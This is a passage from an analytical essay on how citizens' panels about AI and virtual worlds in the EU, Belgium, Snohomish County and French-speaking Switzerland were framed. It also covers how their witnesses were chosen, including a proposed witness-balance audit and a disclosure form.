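About 150 citizens from the 27 member states took part, though a factsheet by the European Commission (2023) gives 140. They first met in Brussels from 24 to 26 February. Experts introduced the subject, and members tried out the technology at an exhibition of nine stands, most run by creative agencies, IT consultancies and technology suppliers. In small groups, they cut up magazines to make collages of good and bad European virtual worlds in 2050. Petit and Oleart object that members made the collages before they knew enough to connect them with reality, and that the final recommendations developed from these collages.

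On the third day, members put questions to the Knowledge Committee, a group of experts who followed the panel and had helped to frame its subject. The committee answered briefly at the end of the day, alongside a troupe of improvising actors who gave comic answers to the same questions. By then the groups had already recorded their first work towards the recommendations. This order is hard to defend, because members who learn the facts late can revise a draft only by giving up something they have already agreed on with people they have just met.

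The second session, from 10 to 12 March, took place online in a virtual world built for the panel. Missions Publiques' *Here's what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse* describes 150 near-identical figures in front of a replica of the Commission's premises. One of the invited experts was the director of industrial metaverse at the carmaker Renault, which uses the technology more than it sells it and so had a weaker commercial interest in it than a company like Meta. The organisers played a three-minute Renault promotional film about how the company uses virtual worlds to streamline its factories. They did not tell members that the film was one-sided, and nobody presented a critical view alongside it.

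Members returned to Brussels from 21 to 23 April to finish and vote on 23 recommendations. On the second day, in the last working group, one member asked for a definition of the metaverse.

Petit and Oleart found that only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies, and it put rewards first. Only one mentioned binding legislation. More than a quarter dealt with research, innovation, development and the labour market, and one included a concern that regulation could make European firms less competitive.

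The members were less mild than this count suggests. The first recommendation in the European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds' *Developing fair and desirable European Virtual Worlds* (2023) is to assess existing labour laws and, where necessary, adjust and harmonise them, which is hard to do without legislating. According to *Virtual worlds for everyone*, an account on a German website, members also wanted rules on when people may stay anonymous and a joint lead by the member states in controlling and regulating virtual worlds. The first value on the panel's list was free choice, with no disadvantage for people who stay out. This gives individual users a right to refuse the technology, but it doesn't address whether the Commission should promote it.

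The Commission adopted its policy on virtual worlds on 11 July 2023. The German account calls it "largely inspired" by the panel. Petit and Oleart concluded that the Commission had kept the citizens' work mostly separate from the policy, citing it on specific points or where it supported the Commission's own arguments. The dispute is difficult to settle because the panel and the Commission wanted similar things. If the members had been able to recommend against promoting virtual worlds, and had done so, the Commission's response would have been a much better test of their influence.

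### How a frame works

Petit and Oleart use "framing" for the way organisers present a subject before and during deliberation, which sets the limits of the discussion. Following Calvert and Warren (2014), they say these limits influence how people form opinions on an issue. Calvert and Warren were interested in both why frames are a problem and how panels might overcome them. A lottery brings together people who would not normally share a frame, and over several weekends some of them may notice the frame they have been given.

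Barisione (2012), whom Petit and Oleart also quote, identified several ways organisers can frame a deliberation. They can choose which viewpoints to admit as legitimate, define the alternatives, or emphasise some elements at the expense of others. All three occurred in the panel on virtual worlds. The choice of speakers determined the viewpoints. Commission staff were the largest group, followed by academics, then companies and IT consultants, and panel members learned little about each speaker's interests. The Commission defined the alternatives when it wrote the question. The emphasis showed in the information kit, whose first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually while shopping online, ahead of any use in medicine or education.

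Members can resist emphasis and one-sided speakers more easily than an assumption built into the question. They may discount a promotional film once they realise what it is, and they can ask to hear other speakers. But every direct answer to a question about what should guide the development of virtual worlds presupposes that someone will develop them. As with Meta's question about AI agents, a member who rejects that assumption has to object to the question itself, in front of a facilitator whose job is to get it answered and a group that has travelled across Europe to answer it.

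The organisers of the Belgian panel on AI asked its members three questions: how they viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought to society, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Petit and Oleart argue that this panel too had to treat AI development as inevitable. The organisers wanted proposals on the direction the EU should take, and stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China.

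The Belgian questions were worded more openly than the Commission's. A panel asked for its view of further development can oppose it, and a question about risks does not presume that the opportunities are greater. But the five-year question again assumes that development will continue, because it makes little sense to "focus on" not doing something. The format made refusal even harder, because the organisers asked for broad visions instead of recommendations. The panel could describe a Europe free of some kind of AI and still not name anyone who would have to stop building it.

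Facilitators also decide during sessions what falls within the question. After a talk on AI in defence, a Belgian member said that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted and called on someone else, although nothing in the three questions excluded that example. The expert briefly took up the point later.

None of this proves that different wording would have produced different conclusions. Nobody ran a second panel with an open question for comparison, and the volunteers may already have been well disposed towards the technology. Petit and Oleart checked each other's notes and those of other observers, but they acknowledge that their description is partly subjective. They have strong evidence about which views members could not easily express, but much weaker evidence about whether many members wanted to express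 them.

### Asking a question that allows a refusal

Organisers can fairly reply that every panel has to narrow its subject. Nine days are not enough for 150 people to discuss virtual worlds, energy use, mining and the power of large companies, and a panel that tries will probably produce recommendations too vague to use. A convener can also respond properly only on matters within its powers. Petit and Oleart concede that some narrowing is inevitable, but object that the Commission narrowed the subject in one direction, away from supply chains, energy consumption and the companies that own the technology.

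The reply justifies limiting the subject but not the answers, since a convener can narrow a subject as much as it likes and still let members say no. "Should state schools use virtual worlds in lessons?" is far narrower than the Commission's question, and a panel could answer it with "no". The Commission instead set a very broad subject and limited the range of answers.

The first step in rewriting the question for the Commission's panel is to decide what members would be rejecting if they said no. The EU can hardly abolish virtual worlds, and a panel that voted for this would get a reply but no action. The Commission does control whether it promotes virtual worlds with public money and favourable rules, so the versions below are about that support. The times are rough estimates for a panel that meets for nine days, as the Commission's did.

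| Question | Answers open to members | Extra time | Cost in focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds? (the Commission's version, shortened) | How | None | None |
| Should the EU support the development of virtual worlds? | Yes or no | One day | Less detail on principles and safeguards |
| Should the EU support virtual worlds now, later or never, and what should it wait for? | Yes, no or not yet | Two days | Much of the discussion turns to forecasts |
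| On what conditions, if any, should the EU support virtual worlds? | Only if, or no | Half a day | Long lists of conditions that nobody has tested |

A panel asked a yes-or-no question needs to hear a proper case against the proposal, from witnesses its members have time to question. The more serious drawback is that if 60 per cent of members vote "no" and the Commission goes ahead anyway, it has no advice from them on how to limit the harm.

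"Not yet" takes longest to consider because members have to compare acting now with acting later. They would need to know how fast the technology is moving, what rivals would do in the meantime and what Europe could learn by waiting. This was manageable for virtual worlds in 2023, since the Commission expected development to take many years. It would be much harder for frontier models because the companies know best what they will release next. A question meant to free members from developers' framing could therefore leave them more dependent on developers for facts.

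The "only if" question requires the least extra work because members of such panels write conditions in any case. It needs the words "if any" because without them it assumes support, just as the original question assumed development. Members would use the extra half-day to test the conditions by asking who would check each one and what would happen if a company failed to meet it. If nobody can answer, the condition can't be enforced, and members ought to know that before they vote.

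For most conveners the last version is the best choice. They could improve it by having members draft the conditions together before voting "yes", "no", "not yet" or "only if" in the final session. Members who intend to vote "no" would then still help write the safeguards, and the convener would get usable advice whatever the result.

### Snohomish County's own use of AI

Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 inhabitants and lies north of Seattle, has since asked a much smaller question, about its government's own use of AI. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold what Americans call a civic assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

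Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains why accounts of the panel's size differ. Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and chose 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. Members met for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026 and received 500 dollars each. Each recommendation needed support from 80 per cent of members in an anonymous vote, and 35 of more than 50 passed.

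The organisers' wording assumed that the county would use AI. The National Civic League's early announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, gave the topic as how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". By the time the assembly began, the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* had shortened this to "How should your local government use AI?", which no longer assumed gains in efficiency but still assumed use. One member told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, that she had gone in hoping to "basically just stop everything" and now understood that this was "completely not an option".

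Even so, the members set conditions. They all supported only one recommendation, which was that the county should use AI only if, after weighing the problem and the tool's merits, it finds that the tool is the best solution. They also called for regular audits, with riskier systems audited on a schedule that reflects the risk. One small group proposed dropping any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, though some thought 5 per cent would be a better limit. These conditions are the best evidence against putting too much weight on wording. Civic Genius gave members a blank page instead of a template, and they had particular tools to think about, which probably made it easier to attach conditions than it would have been for virtual worlds in 2050.

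The high threshold also narrowed the results. A recommendation that the county use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or job categories, got 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of passing. The final report still listed it among the proposals with "broad support".

Most of the facts the members needed were public or held by the county. The assembly had come about partly because two local broadcasters used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of chat logs, which showed city officials using ChatGPT to draft policies and reply to residents. A journalist could not use such a request to get the results of a developer's internal tests. Members also received a list of the county's AI tools. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the list included Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number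 plates and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using all this.

But no county staff explained the list, because the county executive kept employees away to protect the assembly's independence. Councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members asked why they could not question the people whose work they were writing rules for. The executive's worry was reasonable, since the staff had chosen the tools and might have defended them. Written answers, or one staff session chaired by an academic, would have addressed that worry and left members better informed. Councilmember Jared Mead told Sanford that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI, so the council could not answer the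 members' questions either.

Suppliers held some of the missing facts. According to Al Hleileh, a speaker, members asked what happens to residents' data when a supplier is sold, and whether a system could be wrong about a particular person as well as on average. Hleileh's company supported the article by Barrett and Greene, but the questions sound like those a resident would ask. The county can answer the first question from its existing contracts or write the answer into the next one. For the second, it can test a tool on its own cases or refuse to buy from a supplier that will not disclose error rates. A panel that advises a customer can recommend these steps without first learning what the supplier knows.

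The narrow question frustrated Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI largely because of its environmental effects. She complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" whenever anyone raised those effects and kept steering the group back to the topic. The assembly did hear about data centres, and members acted out a public meeting about them, but Rhodes wanted time to write policy. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended keeping to the remit (the specific question on which the council wanted guidance) and to what the county controls directly. The remit is a good reason, but the point about control is weaker because the county does have power over data centres. Less than three weeks after the assembly's last vote, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had paused data centre development for at least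 six months.

Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print them as an appendix to the final report. A convener who asks a narrow question could promise such an appendix at the start. Members who think the question leaves out what matters most would then know they could raise it there, and the others could concentrate on answering the question.

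## Selecting witnesses and measuring their balance

Most panel members know little about AI when they arrive, and as Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues point out in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020), the information members receive seems to influence their opinions more than anything else in the process. A convener can therefore help an industry through the choice of speakers, even when the panel's question is well worded. The Belgian panel of 2024 shows how this might happen and how hard it is to prove, because both its organisers and two outside observers described how the members learned about AI.

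### How the Belgian panel learned about AI

The organisers gave members no briefing book and no opening lecture. The report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union explains that a presentation of what AI is would have set a "framework" for the panel, and that the organisers preferred to start from what citizens thought and felt. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers also expected members to know the broad lines of the debate already. But FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, wrote afterwards that many members were completely unfamiliar with the subject. Members heard a general introduction to AI and to the EU's AI Act only on the second weekend, four weeks into their work and after they had chosen their themes.

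They began instead with the 15 demonstrations. OIDP's *beEU Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an entry for a citizen participation award, calls this a "fair" of applications that government bodies and companies were already using. Members could question the people who ran the stands, and the demonstrations gave everyone something concrete to discuss, which a lecture might not have done.

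But a fair frames the subject just as a lecture does, and members may find the framing harder to notice. A demonstration shows a system working, usually run by someone who wants it to work. It can't easily show the electricity the system uses, the people who labelled its training data or the applicant it wrongly turned down. A convener who likes the format could give two or three stands to people who have studied a system that failed, or who lost money or work because of one.

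The organisers also handed out a list of books, films and television series. Petit and Oleart note that it included *Tools and Weapons*, by the president of Microsoft, and *The Coming Wave*, by a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, along with *Blade Runner 2049* and *Black Mirror*. They call this mix "corporate hagiography and dystopian narratives". The description is unfair to *The Coming Wave*, which is largely a warning. Still, a member who went through the whole list would have learned about the dangers of AI only from fiction or from someone who builds it.

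Petit and Oleart counted more than 40 experts, mostly from academia, consulting and "market-driven fields". The organisers' report names 35 people in a single list of speakers and experts consulted during the preparation. It does not show who did which or how long anyone spoke. Based on the employers listed, 11 worked at universities or a Brussels institute for AI, three at a university hospital and seven for public bodies. At least 11 came from business: two from Microsoft, one from the technology industry's federation, Agoria, and eight from smaller companies, several of them consultancies. The other three are hard to classify. OIDP reports that facilitators monitored the members' speaking time to keep it balanced, but mentions nothing similar for the experts.

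A seven-member oversight committee met four times. Its listed tasks were to watch over the process, with attention to ethical and social concerns, to promote the panel in Belgium and Europe, and to suggest speakers for the closing ceremony. They did not include choosing the witnesses. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes "coordinating with and briefing expert contributors" as part of the job of the consultancy that ran the panel. The committee still had some influence, since the organisers say its advice helped them adjust the process from both "a methodological and political perspective". Combining oversight with promotion was a mistake, because people who have agreed to promote a panel have a reason not to find fault with it.

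Microsoft had an employee among the seven committee members, two names on the list of experts and its president's book on the reading list. The organisers also used its software, with a model from OpenAI, in a trial of automatic transcripts and summaries of the members' discussions. They judged the technology "highly effective", although some of the recordings were too poor to transcribe. Petit and Oleart call the trial unsuccessful. Each of these choices has an innocent explanation, since Microsoft is a large employer with many people who can talk about AI, and most offices use its software. But somebody should have added up the company's roles, because a convener who counts only witnesses will miss the others.

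### The missing critics and the late change

The organisers' list included nobody from a trade union or a digital rights group. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, also found no critical experts from these or other groups concerned with labour or digital justice. Such people were not hard to find in Brussels in early 2024, when European campaigners were publicly arguing that the AI Act fell short on human rights. The panel also did not discuss the badly paid workers, mostly in poorer countries, whose labour goes into AI systems.

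The organisers recorded no reason for these absences. They wrote that they had involved many stakeholders so that citizens could hear different viewpoints, and they presumably thought they had succeeded. The way they matched experts to subjects may partly explain the absences. A convener looking for speakers on AI in hospitals, defence and recruitment will mostly find people who use or sell it in those fields. The resulting list can cover every sector of the economy without including anyone whose job is to raise objections to AI.

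The second finding is more serious. Petit and Oleart report that members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions, and that the organisers changed the selection of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this negative perception. By their account, most of the early experts had presented AI's potential favourably, with deepfakes as the main exception, and none had put forward a frontal critique. Adding optimists would have been good practice if the early speakers had dwelt on the dangers. If Petit and Oleart are right, however, the criticism was the members' own, and the organisers were correcting the members' opinions rather than an imbalance in the evidence. The new speakers also had an unusually good opportunity to affect the text, because experts commented on the draft that weekend.

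This account rests on the observers' notes and their conversations with organisers. The observers quote a single word without saying who used it, and they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. The organisers do not mention the change in their report. During the panel, one of the organisers, Inès da Câmara Santa Clara Gomes, told Democracy Technologies that many members had expressed fears about AI and that listening to these was important for understanding people's concerns. Afterwards the presidency's coordinator, Hendrik Van de Velde, congratulated the members on their positive tone. "It is not fear of a technology that will overwhelm us", he said, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. His comments suggest that the convener would have been less pleased with a gloomy report, but none of this proves that anyone chose speakers to produce a cheerful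 one.

### What the members thought before and after

The organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and at the end. Members scored each statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). These are the average scores for five of the eight items on AI.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI could offer the country new economic opportunities | 4.9 | 4.9 |
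| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| The development of AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

When they arrived, almost all the members fully agreed that AI was useful and good for the economy. This further weakens the case for "re-balancing" them, because they already accepted the benefits when they made their criticisms.

Trust then rose by 1.2 points and worry fell by 0.7. The three members who dropped out cannot explain this, because even if all three had given the lowest possible score for trust, their departure would have raised the average by less than 0.1. The organisers took the figures as confirmation that panels transform their members, and wrote that attitudes towards a panel's subject usually become more positive. They may be right, but a convener should not treat more positive attitudes as a sign of a good panel. People can come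 to trust AI more because they have learned that some fears were groundless, or because they spent three weekends with people who like it, and the averages would look the same in both cases. The panel also had no control group, unlike Meta's 2023 forum.

The largest shift, 1.4 points, was on employment, the subject on which a trade union would have had the most to say. The result is also puzzling, because the members' own message on work warns of rising unemployment. Perhaps they thought the threat was real but manageable. A few interviews would have clarified this.

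Members remained critical in places. Missions Publiques points out that they were stricter than the AI Act on deepfakes and human involvement in decisions. According to Petit and Oleart, the experts had been least favourable about deepfakes too. This match is consistent with members tending to follow their witnesses, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and deepfakes were also in the news. Members do not always follow the experts closely. In a 2021 online panel in Finland on measures against Covid-19, neither the experts' fields nor their speaking order had a systematic effect on members' views.

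### Who should choose the witnesses

In Belgium, the convener and its contractor chose the witnesses. This is the quickest method, and it lets one team plan a coherent programme. Roberts and colleagues rank it as the least desirable method and give the highest rank to letting panel members name the witnesses themselves. A convener with a settled policy can invite people who support that policy. Probably more often, busy organisers invite people they already know, and a ministry that works with industry all year knows many people there. A contractor may also hesitate to invite someone who will embarrass the client.

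A mixed committee can prevent some of this if its members disagree with one another. The Belgian committee would have been a poor choice, since it had a member from Microsoft and none from a union or a digital rights group. Even a well-composed committee only decides whom to invite. Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013–14. A board drew up the list of witnesses, and the organisers had to recruit them. The organisers approached 25 people to fill seven places. All seven witnesses were men, because none of the women invited could come, and one was a board member who stepped in when nobody else would. A similar project on electricity in Canada approached 34 people for seven places. The witnesses who appear may therefore be less balanced than the committee planned, because the final selection depends on who is available.

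Developers are likely to find it easier than other groups to send witnesses. None of the panels that Roberts and colleagues compared paid their witnesses a fee. Company staff can usually attend as part of their job, whereas a campaigner from a group with four employees may have to give up a weekend. Five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought a fee would be inappropriate or unnecessary, and one said that payment "compromises your position". But the company's witness is already being paid by the company to attend. A convener could offer the same modest fee to everyone whose employer is not paying them for the day.

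Interest groups can also nominate their own witnesses, which protects the convener from the complaint that it picked a weak opponent. Oregon does something like this when citizens' panels review proposals before a public vote. In a 2014 review of a proposed ban on growing some genetically modified plants, the supporters sent people from their official campaign and the organisers found the opponents. Nomination works when both sides are organised. On AI, developers and their trade federations could name a speaker within a day, but people who label training data, or whose benefits an algorithm has stopped, often have nobody to nominate them. Organised groups may also choose their most persuasive speaker over the person who knows most.

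Members can request witnesses, as they did in two juries on nuclear waste and fuel in South Australia in 2016. The first jury, of 50 people, chose from a list of 85 who had made submissions to a public inquiry. The second, of 350, had a list of 200 names. The jurors had a real choice and added 40 of these names, but a group of stakeholders with an interest in the outcome had proposed the other 160. On an unfamiliar subject, members may not know whom they need to hear, and Roberts and colleagues warn that they may pick people who agree with them. They may also ask for somebody famous. If the most famous people in AI run the largest companies, members' requests could increase the developers' share of the witnesses.

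Methods of choosing witnesses fail in different enough ways that combining them is safer than relying on one. Panels on energy and infrastructure in two Australian states let the organisers or an oversight panel choose the first day's speakers and let jurors choose the later ones. For a panel on AI, a committee that includes at least one critic of the industry could choose the opening witnesses, and groups likely to gain or lose could each nominate one more. The convener would keep about a third of the places open for witnesses whom members request after their first meeting. The Belgian panel had four weeks between weekends, long enough to find most of the people its members might have asked for. The organisers should need the committee's agreement to change the list after that, and somebody should tell the members the reason for any change.

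### Auditing a list of forty witnesses

The share of company employees among the witnesses is easy to calculate, but it can miss other financial ties to the industry. Suppose that a panel hears 40 witnesses, about as many as the Belgian panel heard, and that 10 are company staff, six are academics with company funding and eight are consultants who sell AI services. The convener can truthfully announce that industry supplied only 25 per cent of the witnesses, although 24 of the 40, or 60 per cent, have a financial stake in it.

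Speaking time also affects the balance. If the 10 company staff speak for 20 minutes each and the other 30 witnesses for 8 minutes each, company staff give 200 of the 440 minutes of testimony, or 45 per cent.

| Witnesses | Number | Share of witnesses | Minutes each | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 10 | 25% | 20 | 45% |
| Consultants who sell AI services | 8 | 20% | 8 | 15% |
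| Academics with company funding | 6 | 15% | 8 | 11% |
| No known financial stake | 16 | 40% | 8 | 29% |

People with a stake have 71 per cent of the time in total. An honest person could therefore describe the same programme as 25, 45, 60 or 71 per cent industry, depending on what they count.

The higher figures probably overstate the problem. A consultant who helps companies comply with regulation may do better under strict rules than under none, and a small grant from years ago may have no effect on what a professor says today. The 25 per cent figure understates the problem, because it puts a consultant whose whole income depends on selling AI in the same category as a judge or a nurse. The convener should publish the whole table and let readers decide which figure matters.

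An audit is more useful before the event than after it, when the convener can no longer change the programme. Giving all 40 witnesses 11 minutes would reduce the company staff's share of the time from 45 to 25 per cent without lengthening the sessions. People with a stake would still have 60 per cent of the time, and only a different list of witnesses could change that. Adding eight witnesses without a stake, at 8 minutes each, would reduce the stakeholders to half of the list and add about an hour of testimony.

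Speaking time can differ widely between witnesses. At a British citizens' summit on climate change in 2007, described by Roberts and colleagues, a government speaker had 20 minutes, half of the total, while speakers from business, the unions, a consumer body and academia had five each.

The published record is too incomplete to fill in the table for the Belgian panel. Business supplied at least 11 of the 35 names, or 31 per cent, but the record does not include the funding or the minutes. A full audit would also have to cover the 15 demonstrations, which took up much of the first afternoon, and identify who commented on the draft.

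### What to balance, and when balance misleads

A witness list can be balanced by employer and still be one-sided in every other respect. A professor with no company money may oppose all new rules, and an employee of a developer may want development to slow down, as the head of Anthropic does. Nor do people's views on danger reliably predict their views on policy. Some campaigners for workers or artists agree with the industry's optimists that talk of human extinction is a distraction, but disagree with them about almost everything else. Of two people who think AI could kill us all, one may want a halt and the other a faster programme under government control.

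The convener should therefore start with policy views, because these correspond to the answers that members can give. If the panel may answer "yes", "no", "not yet" or "only if", it needs at least one capable person to argue for each. The convener should then check who employs the witnesses. If everyone who argues for "yes" would profit from it, the convener should look for a supporter who would not, and such people usually exist. Witnesses' views on how dangerous AI is matter a great deal if the panel is asked how fast to build frontier models, but very little if it is asked whether a county should use software to summarise meetings.

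Equal numbers of witnesses on each side are the wrong target when specialists have largely settled a question of fact. For example, chatbots sometimes invent facts, and a panel that heard one witness say so and another deny it would leave with a false idea of the evidence. But the convener has to decide which questions are settled, and could abuse this power by declaring an awkward dispute closed. It is safer to tell members about a minority view and how few specialists hold it.

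Two witnesses can also disagree and still share an important assumption. A large developer and a start-up might argue about who should get public money for AI, and the members would hear two sides that both favour spending it. In each place, the Scottish juries heard two witnesses for wind farms, two against and one "neutral" witness. All seven witnesses later said that this format was a problem, most of them because a complex issue has more than two sides.

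Jurors found the neutral witness's introduction helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted its neutrality, and one complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". Anyone who introduces AI to a panel will have opinions too. A convener would do better to drop the word "neutral", choose someone who explains things well, and have two witnesses who disagree comment on the talk straight afterwards.

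A programme that looks balanced can still favour witnesses who are better prepared. One Scottish witness thought it unfair to put industry, with its "slick presentations", next to voluntary groups. A developer can bring a polished demonstration of its newest product, while a critic may have only a few slides prepared in a hurry. Organisers could give every witness the same template and the same help with it at little cost.

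### A disclosure form for witnesses

Panel members can't allow for a witness's interest if they don't know about it. The Brussels Times' *First of its kind*, an article about the Belgian panel's first weekend, quotes one of the experts and identifies him only as a "data scientist". The organisers' report lists his employer as a company called Sparkle. He said mainly that members had enjoyed learning about AI, and nothing he said was improper, but readers can't tell from "data scientist" who pays him.

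The form below should take a witness about ten minutes. It has been filled in for an invented consultant who is speaking to a panel on whether a city should use AI to process housing applications.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Who employs you, and who else has done so in the past five years? | A data consultancy with 30 staff; before that, a bank |
| Which companies that develop or sell AI have given you or your team money, shares, computing power or free access in that time? Roughly how much? | Free access to one developer's models, worth about €5,000 a year; no shares |
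| Who are your organisation's three largest funders or customers? | Two insurers and a regional government |
| Which answer to the panel's question would benefit you or your organisation? | "Yes": we might bid for the work |
| Which answer have you argued for in public? | "Yes", with a right of appeal to a human |
| How serious do you think the risks of this use of AI are? | Moderate; wrongful refusals worry me most |
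| Does any agreement limit what you may say about a company? | Yes, about our customers' data |
| Who proposed you as a witness, who is paying for your time today, and who helped with your presentation? | The city's IT department; my employer; nobody |

The last two questions matter more for AI than for most subjects. Someone who has worked for a developer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and panel members who know this will not take the witness's silence about a problem as a sign that there isn't one. The question about the presentation would show whether a company's communications team wrote the talk for an apparently independent speaker.

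Every witness should fill in the form, including trade unionists, campaigners and civil servants. A charity that warns about AI may depend on a donor who shares its fears, and an official may have spent two years negotiating the law under discussion. Requiring answers only from industry would also give companies a fair reason to complain. The convener could give panel members the answers before each session and ask the witness to read out the first four.

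Some witnesses will refuse to disclose their interests, and recruitment is already difficult. A convener could let them speak anyway and show members what they left blank. Disclosure may also make members too suspicious. Two of the Scottish witnesses felt that an obvious vested interest "cheapens the value of the evidence", but on some questions only the person with the interest knows the answer. A facilitator can remind members that an interest is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

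The convener should publish the forms with the final report, together with the audit table, the method of selection and a list of the kinds of organisation that declined to come. That would be unusual. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 British panels on climate change and found that none gave a detailed account of how it had chosen its experts, or the people who oversaw them. The refusals are worth publishing because they help readers tell whether a group is missing from the witness list because it declined or because the organisers chose not to invite it. Without them, readers could not tell which of these explained the absence of trade unions from the Belgian list.

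## Using university researchers as the main source

A convener who wants fewer company employees among the witnesses will probably turn to a university. The Citizens' Assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland relied heavily on EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. An EPFL research centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, hosted it, helped to pay for it and supplied its main speaker. The organisers listed nobody as speaking for a company, so the panel was independent of developers in the most obvious sense. But EPFL builds AI models itself and works with companies that sell AI.

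### The assembly of November 2025

According to the final report, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a short questionnaire to all 7,000 addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, which had balanced them by age and sex. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 offered to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views.

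The adjustment reduced the share of graduates, who made up 44 per cent of the respondents and 49 per cent of the volunteers, to 37.5 per cent of the members. People well to the right politically were scarcer among the volunteers than among the respondents. The draw raised their share to 8 per cent of the members, though that was only three people. Nine in ten recipients never replied, and the organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew little about AI.

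Members met at the EPFL AI Center on 1–2 and 15–16 November 2025. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor of digital epidemiology and co-director of the centre, gave an introduction covering the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and "Swiss initiatives". Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Members began drafting key messages for the report's preamble that same day, after hearing one expert and two politicians.

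Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes scientific and technical competence in Swiss politics. Salathé lists CH++ in his Bluesky profile, so the only two experts the organisers named are both linked to the association. The organisers named nobody from a trade union or a digital rights group, but others may have spoken too, since the two names are introduced with "notably".

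Members grouped their concerns into eight clusters and reduced these to five on the second weekend. They dropped one theme as a separate issue, but the report does not identify it, which makes the panel harder to judge. On the last day they wrote their proposals, voted where they disagreed and watched the final edits on a large screen.

The organisers describe no expert sessions on the second weekend. This protected the draft from the kind of late intervention that observers criticised in Belgium, but it also meant that nobody tested the proposals. Members asked for a label, backed by a digital signature, to prove that a human had made a work. Any computer scientist there could have told them that a signature can show who registered a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether that person wrote the text or got it from a chatbot.

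The organisers count 20 proposals, though the published lists contain 19. Several would be unwelcome to developers, including a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a right for authors to keep their work out of AI systems. In the preamble, members also wanted everyone to be free not to use AI.

### Why a university looks like the answer

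In the survey before the assembly, respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to develop and use AI responsibly. Their ratings show why a university seems a natural host.

| Organisation | High trust | Low or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | 9% |
| Swiss public authorities | 42% | 16% |
| Technology companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 10% | 50% |
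| Social media companies (Meta, TikTok) | 2% | 83% |

People who trust universities may be more likely to answer a university survey, so the first figure could be too high. But the University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science*, which summarises a separate national survey from 2025, also found strong public support for scientific research. This bias is unlikely to explain the 47-point gap between universities and technology companies.

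Universities present themselves as a counterweight to those companies. Stanford HAI (2026) announced an alliance with the Swiss National AI Institute, which EPFL and ETH Zurich jointly run, and promised open models that would put society's values before commercial interests. The claim has some merit, because a professor with a permanent post can criticise a product without losing their salary, which a company's employee usually can't.

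However, the trust figures show whom respondents trusted to develop AI responsibly, whereas the convener needs someone to explain AI to a panel, including the case against developing it or against paying universities to do so. EPFL, which develops AI, also explained it at this assembly.

### What EPFL stood to gain

One of the members' requests to politicians was for lasting funding for AI research and development. The French text of the EPFL AI Center's original report, the only version that members approved, gives as examples "EPFL, EPFZ, hautes écoles et universités, projet Apertus". EPFZ is the French abbreviation for ETH Zurich. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had released Apertus, a language model, about two months before the assembly.

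EPFL and ETH Zurich jointly lead the programme behind Apertus. The EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* lists three project leaders for the version released in July 2026, two of them EPFL professors. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the money and computing time came mainly from the supercomputing centre and the board that oversees the federal technical universities, with contributions from Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company. Swisscom also gives its business customers access to the model. The assembly was therefore asking the state to keep funding EPFL, which hosted it, and a model EPFL helped develop.

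The members may have had good reasons to support Apertus, a public model whose workings anyone can inspect, especially if they distrusted American companies as much as the survey respondents did. Apertus had also been in the news. But the main speaker had talked about open models and Swiss initiatives, and he very likely mentioned Apertus, the best-known example. None of the named speakers had an evident reason to argue that the money would be better spent elsewhere, for instance on paying people to test the commercial models that 70 per cent of respondents already used.

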